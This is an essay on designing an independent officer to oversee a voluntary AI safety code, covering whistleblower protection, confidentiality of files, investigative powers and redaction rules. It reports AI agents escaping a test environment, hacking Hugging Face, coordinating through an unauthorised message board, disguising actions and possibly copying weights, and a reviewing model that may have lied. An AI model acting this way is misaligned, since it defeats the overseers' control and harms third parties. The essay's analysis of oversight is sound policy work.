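In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to use contracts to silence criticism about risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An officer's staff could serve as the independent organisation.

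Anonymous reporting helps people who have already decided they have something to report. That September, Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argued in MIT Technology Review for an AI safety hotline that would help employees earlier. They could describe a worry informally to experts and find out whether it deserved a formal report. Some would learn that the problem was harmless or already well understood, which would spare them a risky decision and the investigators a weak case.

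The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, already runs a service of this kind, called Third Opinion. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), an employee can anonymously ask independent experts questions over a secure platform, and the employee and the group choose the experts together. The group also refers employees to specialist lawyers, many of whom work without charge, and offers grants for legal defence.

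Third Opinion is meant for questions that do not reveal confidential information, so its experts can tell an engineer whether a certain kind of test result would be alarming, but they cannot look at the result. An officer could look at it if signatories agreed in the code that staff may show the officer confidential material. Staff at every signatory could also go to the same officer for advice. At present they depend on their own employer's arrangements. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven frontier developers, found wide differences in what staff could report, how well the company protected them and how independent the reviewers were.

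Employees have a lot to lose if they misjudge a concern. Ganz and Koch put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares or similar rights, and warn that laws against retaliation rarely mention such pay explicitly. Many employees also hold US visas that depend on their job.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The report must concern a breach of the law or a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one of several specified ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people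 or to more than $1 billion in damage.

These protections would not fit an independent officer well. The law does not protect reports made to a private officer, and a company could break a voluntary code in many ways without risking anywhere near 50 deaths. Ganz and Koch point out that some American states also do not clearly protect what lawyers call duty speech, or things an employee says as part of the job. Safety researchers are paid to report risks every day, so in those states an employer could argue that a researcher it dismissed was only doing ordinary work and never became a whistleblower.

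Ganz and Koch want the law to cover duty speech and to protect contractors, former employees and outside evaluators. They also recommend presuming that any dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation. Signatories to a code could act before legislators do by promising that any worker may consult the officer, that doing so never counts as leaking, and that punishing someone for it is itself a breach. The officer could then investigate any such punishment.

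### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why staff might want such a promise. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

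Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason.

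Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The three fired researchers wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

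OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. The company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It declined to discuss individual cases further, but agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

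Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot fairly publish, and companies do need to stop staff from reading executives' email or giving away trade secrets. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company dismissed him over contacts it had assigned him to make, without telling him which of them had crossed a line. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the request and calls clear rules a key early test of whether OpenAI wants to undo the damage.

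An officer could have told Korbak and Balesni in advance what they were allowed to share with METR, and both sides could have cited a written answer later. Advice about METR would not have helped Wang. After the dismissals, the officer could have read OpenAI's internal findings and announced whether they supported its explanation, without publishing personal details. OpenAI would have good reason to object to an outsider reviewing all its personnel decisions, so a code could limit the officer to deciding whether a company had punished someone for contact with the officer or with an approved evaluator. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, would also benefit, because they depend on staff willing to talk to them.

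### Could regulators or litigants obtain the officer's files?

The officer's files would contain companies' descriptions of their doubts about unreleased models and the names of employees who had come forward. Regulators investigating an AI company, or anyone suing one, would want to read these files.

Ontario protects such files by law. Nobody can make the commissioner or her staff testify in civil cases about their work, and the duty of confidentiality overrides the province's freedom of information law. Courts can still obtain information in criminal proceedings, however, and a commissioner who finds reasonable grounds during an inquiry to suspect a crime must refer the matter to the authorities.

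An officer created by a voluntary code would have no such law to rely on. Signatories could promise each other confidentiality, but their promises would not bind a court or a regulator. In 1997, a US federal appeals court refused in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* to recognise a legal privilege for a company ombudsman, so the company could not use one to withhold the ombudsman's documents from a former employee who was suing it. A company that shares its lawyers' advice with an officer might also lose the right to keep that advice secret.

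Outside groups that deal with AI companies have already faced such demands. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed two advocacy groups, Encode and The Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI asked for their communications with former OpenAI employees, among others. Encode's lawyer called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. An employee who had confided in either group would have had reason to worry, whatever OpenAI's motive.

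METR is the closest existing case to an independent officer. Reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought evidence from METR are only partly confirmed. On 30 September 2026, a commission official confirmed an investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it covered a prominent safety watchdog as well as the developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* reported, citing one source, that the commission planned to demand information and testimony from METR too.

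The commission has confirmed demands to other organisations, but not to METR. In mid-October it subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* relayed a report that outside organisations would receive subpoenas later. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that unnamed people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), published on 4 November, still listed METR as part of the investigation but reported no demand to it. The commission therefore appears to have planned to seek evidence from METR, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it did.

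Regulators have a strong incentive to seek information from outsiders when a company resists providing it. In its November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has yet tested these allegations. Regulators who felt they were getting so little from a company would naturally turn to an officer who had already collected the records and interviewed the staff.

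This creates a problem for the safe harbour, which works only if the company writes down everything it knows. Its lawyers will hesitate to allow a frank account of a model's dangers that a plaintiff might later use in court. A law like Ontario's would be the surest remedy. It should protect requests for advice and the identities of employees, but not the company's own test results, or developers could hide evidence by sending it to the officer.

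Until such a law exists, the officer can reduce the risk by keeping fewer records. Staff could read sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, and employees could consult the ombudsman without giving their names. The officer could also promise to warn a company or employee about any subpoena, where the law allows, so they have time to contest it. Ontario's commissioner may destroy most records after ten years unless an inquiry or criminal charge is pending. An AI officer could set a much shorter period for records of employees' questions, as long as the office followed it routinely and stopped destroying records once it expected a legal demand.

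## What access and powers does an investigation need?

To investigate an allegation and reach a finding that rivals, customers and governments can rely on, the officer needs access to records, staff and models that the company controls. A company can grant most of this access by contract when it signs the code, by agreeing to keep records, open its systems and free its staff to talk. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and if a signatory later refuses to cooperate, the officer can do little beyond going to court or arbitration or announcing the refusal. A statute can oblige anyone to produce documents or testify, and can make it a crime to lie or destroy evidence.

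An investigation has roughly eight steps, and the officer needs a different power for each:

| Step | Power the officer needs | What a contract can grant | What only a statute can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | To open a case without a complaint | All of it, for signatories | Authority over companies that never signed |
| Preliminary assessment | To see key documents and set the scope | All of it | Legal penalties for ignoring the request |
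| Preservation | To stop anyone deleting or altering records | A duty to keep them | Criminal penalties for destroying them |
| Documents and systems | To search as well as ask | Access at signatories | Access at suppliers and other outsiders |
| Interviews | To question people in private | Current staff | Unwilling former staff, and testimony under oath |
| Technical tests | To run the models involved | Models and computing power | Tests on models of companies that never signed |
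| Company's reply | To set a deadline | All of it | Very little |
| Finding | To decide whether the company broke the code | All of it | Penalties in law |

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's team at Anthropic probably comes closest to having the access an officer would need. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees now work there as embedded evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged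 information or model architecture.

METR has a broad remit to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Other evaluators have narrower remits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic decides which organisations get access and how much each may see.

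OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. None of these evaluators appears to be responsible for judging whether a developer kept a voluntary code.

### Opening a case and setting its scope

Complaints from staff, rivals or victims will start some cases. An officer also needs the power to open own-initiative investigations, which require no complaint or permission. Signatories can grant this power by accepting it in the code, but it is of little use if the officer never learns of possible problems. The code should therefore require signatories to report serious concerns raised internally.

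The Hugging Face incident shows how much time reports of internal alarms could save. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found on 5 July 2026 that AI agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the attack on 20 July. An officer who received internal alarms would have learned of the agents' behavior about two weeks before an officer who relied on complaints would have learned of OpenAI's involvement in the attack.

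The officer next makes a preliminary assessment of whether the alleged conduct would break a commitment the company accepted, and whether there is enough evidence to justify disrupting the company's work. A contract can require the company to provide a first set of documents within days. It should also let the officer set the scope of the investigation, because a company that sets the scope can exclude awkward questions.

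OpenAI had a large say over the scope of the outside inquiry into the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the dates to cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended or how well the company responded. METR had said explicitly that this would not be a comprehensive root-cause investigation, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out. An officer limited to the same seven questions could have learned a great deal about the agents without being able to say whether OpenAI had broken a promise, because the relevant promises concern safeguards.

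The day before it agreed to those terms, METR had published a proposal for much fuller investigations, in which investigators would also trace how the misbehaviour arose in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported METR's view that such investigations could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. An officer could reasonably start with a narrow inquiry too, but would need the right to widen it without the company's permission.

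### Preserving and searching the records

The officer has to act early in ordering the company to preserve records, because some data disappears in normal operation and AI agents may tamper with the rest. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face agents' actions and reasoning. It estimated that more than 7% contained actions the agents had deliberately disguised. All the examples it found were small experiments. It saw no agent successfully delete or rewrite a log afterwards, but could not rule this out.

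METR has argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. A code should therefore require that, as soon as a serious alarm sounds, signatories copy the relevant logs to a place where neither the agents nor the staff under investigation can alter them.

Once the records are safe, the officer has to find the relevant ones. The investigators who visited OpenAI could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. For their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, and they significantly expanded and revised their report. METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming, yet the first set it supplied was incomplete. A company with something to hide could withhold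 records deliberately, and an officer who can only request data might never notice.

Access like an employee's makes an investigator less dependent on what the company hands over. METR relied more on such material in its earlier work at Anthropic. For one review, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator with a company laptop can also look for documents that nobody thought to mention.

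Anthropic's exclusions would still hinder some investigations. If someone alleged that a customer had used a model to plan an attack and the company had ignored it, the officer would need that customer's conversations, perhaps with the names removed. Legal privilege could be a greater obstacle. After the incident, OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Privilege may cover some of what those experts wrote. An officer should therefore have a right to the underlying logs, so that a company cannot withhold the facts by having its lawyers commission the only account of them.

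Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds model architecture from its evaluators because they may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The concern is fair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An officer would seldom need the architecture to settle whether a company ran a promised test. The officer, not the company, should decide when it is needed.

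Investigators can run a model on the company's own machines and inspect the logs of who had access to its weights without holding a copy, so an officer has little need to take weights away. Outside access may also make theft of the weights more likely, which is a good reason not to let an officer take them. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

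### Interviews

An officer would need to interview staff, because records often leave out why somebody made a decision. The investigators at OpenAI spoke in some depth with nine researchers, mainly to understand the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data. An officer would also have to question managers, security staff and anyone who had objected, preferably without their bosses present. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private staff interviews.

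A contract can give the officer considerable access to witnesses. The company can tell its staff to attend interviews, release them from their confidentiality agreements and promise not to punish them for what they say. But it cannot make a reluctant witness truthful, and it has little power over people who have left, such as the two dismissed OpenAI researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A code should also release former staff from their confidentiality duties so that those who want to talk to the officer can, though only a statute could compel the others to do so.

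### Testing the models

Investigators usually have to run a model to find out why it misbehaved or whether a safeguard would have stopped it. In July, METR proposed that investigators be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. In more demanding experiments, investigators would remove parts of that data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changed.

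METR got much less than this at OpenAI. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI had encrypted the model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible and preserves the evidence, but a code should let an officer require the company to reopen such a model in a sealed environment, with the company's security staff present.

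The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). Over six days, they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It made errors that METR took some time to catch and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

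Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-written summaries to examine information too sensitive to share directly. METR's experience is a reason not to rely on them when investigating whether an AI misbehaved, at least if the model writing the summaries is from the same family as that AI. An officer could use a different developer's model, but the company would object to sending its secrets to a competitor. Running an open model on the company's own machines would avoid this, though that model might be less capable.

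Few people can do this work. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but an officer would usually investigate one allegation at a time, which takes fewer people. For example, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Simultaneous complaints against three companies could still overwhelm a small office, so it would need agreements to borrow specialists at short notice.

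### The company's reply and the finding

Before reaching a finding, the officer should show the company the evidence and let it correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to do this while preventing them from influencing the conclusions. This separation is hard to maintain in practice. For example, OpenAI gave METR feedback that went beyond removing confidential material, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report in response.

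METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. An officer would face less of this pressure if signatories had agreed to investigations in advance and could not cancel one because they disliked the previous one. The officer should also set a deadline for the developer's reply and publish any disagreement over the facts alongside the finding.

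If a company withholds evidence, the code can treat the refusal as a separate breach. It can also let the officer assume that missing records would have hurt the company's case, unless the company has a good explanation. Both rules work by contract, but neither helps when the officer does not know that the evidence exists.

### How sure can an investigator be?

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. The examples of breaches in the table are inferred from the researchers' descriptions of each level.

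| Level | Access and confidence | Feasibility in January 2026 | A breach it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on company information, mainly about one system | The best of current practice | A company skipped a promised test on a particular model |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Managers ignored warnings, or protection for model weights existed only on paper |
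| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible | A company broke a limit somewhere in its internal use of AI |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | A company hid a model or falsified its records |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. METR's inquiry at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-1, since it covered one incident and relied on data the company supplied. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. At those two levels, an officer with the powers described above could settle most disputes about testing, security and management, but could not promise to catch a company determined to deceive. To catch such a company, the officer would depend heavily on employees willing to come forward.

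The length of an audit matters as well as its depth. A conclusion about a company's current safeguards can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An officer's statement that a company currently complies with the code would need an expiry date, though a finding about a past event, such as a test the company skipped last March, would not.

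### A resident at one company or an officer at all of them

An evaluator who stays at one company learns which records exist, whom to ask and what normal work looks like, and may notice a problem before anyone complains. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. However, bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss. Anthropic chose METR and has not given any outside body the authority to make it keep METR on.

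An officer with the same access at every signatory could also compare them. If one developer says a safeguard is impossible to build, a resident evaluator may have to take its word, but an officer may have seen the safeguard working at a rival. The officer could also apply one definition of a "new model" to all of them and tell whether an incident was one company's failure or a problem across the industry.

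METR has already tested this kind of access in a limited pilot. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents escaped test environments or hid what they had done. No single company's records could have revealed that pattern. But participation was voluntary, and xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. Under a code with an officer, a signatory could not opt out of an inquiry that it expected to go badly.

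Giving the officer access to every company increases the risk to trade secrets. Under Anthropic's agreement, even METR staff who work with the company on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. An officer would need similar barriers to sharing information between the teams at different companies, and would lose some of the benefit of comparing them. One workable arrangement would be for embedded evaluators to stay in place and refer suspected breaches to the officer, who would investigate with a separate team. The evaluators' contracts would have to permit these referrals.

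### The Hugging Face incident as a case for an officer

If an officer had existed in July 2026, someone could have alleged that OpenAI had broken a voluntary commitment. The White House Accord was still two months away, so the most relevant commitment would have been the one OpenAI made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. The officer would have had to decide whether OpenAI kept developing or deploying a model after it knew, or should have known, that its safeguards could not contain the model. The attack alone would not have proved this.

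OpenAI's technical report says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching parts of the internet that it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were again leaving each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed some weaknesses, and it resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says that, at the time, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

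So some of OpenAI's staff knew about the message board in June, while those leaders apparently did not know about it in July. An officer would need to find out where the information stopped. The records to collect would include:

- the version of OpenAI's safety framework then in force, and any assessment of the research model against its thresholds;
- the alarms, incident tickets and staff messages from late May to 20 July;
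- the decision to resume testing on 7 July, including who approved it, what they had read and whether anyone objected;
- the agents' messages and transcripts for the whole period, including those from before 7 July;
- access and network logs for 13 to 19 July, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems;
- Hugging Face's logs, to check OpenAI's account against a source that OpenAI does not control.

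The agents' early messages may be hard to recover. OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh copy of the affected system on 6 July had erased them, and METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. But OpenAI's technical report says staff preserved the old system's storage when they took it offline. Both statements could be true if the stored copy still holds the messages, so the officer would ask to examine it.

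The most important witnesses would be the team that noticed the agent's behaviour in May, the on-call staff who let the June test continue, and whoever approved the restart. The officer would interview each of them separately, before they had read one another's accounts, and then ask the leaders what they had been told. The researchers who ran the tests could explain what they had expected the model to do. Hugging Face's security staff and CrowdStrike's investigators would also have evidence, but OpenAI's signature on a code would not oblige either company to provide it. Hugging Face, as the victim, would probably cooperate anyway.

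The officer would have OpenAI rebuild the safeguards as they stood on 7 July, in an environment sealed off from outside systems, and run the research model behind them. If the model repeatedly defeated them, the officer would ask whether a competent review of the May and June evidence would have predicted this. A search of the training records could show how often similar behaviour had occurred before. OpenAI has reported that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The officer could check that figure, but it would not settle the case, because the original tests ran without those protections and the Seoul promise covers development as well as release.

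If OpenAI's framework set a threshold that covered models in internal testing, and the people who approved the restart knew that agents had repeatedly escaped their limits, the officer could well find a breach. If the warnings never reached those people, the officer would have to decide whether the promise required OpenAI to have a system for passing them on. If the framework did not cover internal testing, the officer might have to clear OpenAI of a breach while criticising how it handled the alarms.

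A separate allegation might concern OpenAI's 2023 promise to protect its model weights. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who noted that public evidence did not rule out that agents had copied their own weights out of the company, though he doubted they had. The relevant events took place after 13 July, outside the period METR examined. The officer would need the network logs to settle what happened. Proof that weights had leaked would not by itself establish a breach, because the companies promised only to invest in protection.

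OpenAI could have agreed by contract to nearly everything on this list, but it had no such agreement with anyone. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. Six House members from both parties had already proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, so a developer could no longer choose any auditor it liked.

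## What should the officer publish, and what penalties can follow?

A company that accepts an investigation may still want to keep the result private. Under a voluntary code, publication is the only penalty an officer can impose alone, so a company that controls the report's text can largely decide how it is punished.

The officer would need to publish four kinds of document. One of these, an annual report, would include how many companies and employees asked for advice, how many complaints the office received, how many investigations the officer opened and how long they took. It would also list every signatory and whether each one gave the access it had promised.

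A case finding would deal with one allegation. It would name the company, quote the commitment, set out the evidence and the company's reply, and explain whether the company had broken the code. The officer should also publish findings that clear a company, at least when the allegation is already public. Otherwise people who heard the accusation might never learn that it was wrong.

A notice of non-cooperation would be much shorter. It would record what the officer asked for, when, and what the company refused. It would not suggest that the company broke the underlying commitment, because the officer would not know whether it had. A finding may take months, but the officer could publish a notice the day after a deadline passed, which would make stalling less attractive.

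Publishing anonymised guidance would turn advice given privately to one company into rules that every signatory can use. Readers could often guess which company had asked, so the officer should restate the answer as a general rule, for example about how much extra training makes a model "new". The officer should also wait until the product behind the question has launched before publishing it.

### Who controls the text at Anthropic and OpenAI?

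In October 2026, CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic softened its position during the talks. Infobae quotes the terms Anthropic gave METR's embedded team. These are better for the evaluator than the terms OpenAI gave Apollo Research a month later, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

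| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | None | No general veto, but OpenAI can keep out some evidence from staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | No right to delay reported | OpenAI can request one |
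| Comment on the limits | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affected its conclusions |

The rule on staff evidence would hinder an officer the most. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI says it has a process for providing formal confirmations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule may prevent misunderstandings in a study of how models behave, but in an investigation of a breach it would let the accused company decide whether the public hears from the main witness.

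Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An officer under the same restriction could not publish a full finding about the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased model carried out most of it.

Limits on access can have the same effect as redactions, because an assessor cannot publish what it never saw. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The right to describe such limits is therefore valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", and Apollo has already used the right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety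 Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that the terms were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

A separate METR project shows how much evidence a company can remove from a report without changing its conclusion. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

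METR still published some conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An officer would have to publish judgements of this kind. Readers could learn METR's opinion about the threshold but could not check most of the reasons for it.

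Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, since a report about dangerous acceleration should not cause more of it. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position should not judge its own redactions, because investors would also want to know what was driving its progress.

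### A test for redactions

By contrast, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would no longer have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, and they could tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra adds that rival developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult.

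Cotra and McCandlish are partly talking about different evidence. Details of how a company monitors its agents could make rivals safer, while details of how it trains them could make rivals faster. A test for redactions should tell the two apart, and it should put the burden on the company:

- The company must name a specific harm that publication would cause, such as helping an attacker, giving rivals a valuable method they lack, or identifying an employee who spoke in confidence.
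- It must show that a milder step would not prevent the harm. The officer might give a range instead of a figure, describe a document without quoting it, or wait until the company has fixed a weakness.
- Embarrassment, a lower share price and the risk of a lawsuit do not count as harms.
- The company's name, the commitment, the verdict, the seriousness of any breach and the company's level of cooperation always stay in.

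Under this test, Anthropic could have withheld the techniques behind its speed-up, but it would have found it harder to justify removing a rough estimate of how large the speed-up was.

If delaying publication is enough, the delay should have an end date. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and an officer could use the same limit for a weakness that attackers might exploit.

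The officer should make the first decision on each redaction. But an officer who wants to look tough may publish too much, so the company should be able to appeal to an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, whom the signatories have accepted before any dispute arises. The reviewer would see the full text and rule within perhaps ten working days. Meanwhile, the officer would publish everything the company had not challenged. Such a review is practical. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope. Unlike the reviewer's ruling, however, METR's published judgement could not restore a redacted passage.

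### Secret ratings in the nuclear industry

The best argument for keeping findings secret comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. All the utilities belong to it.

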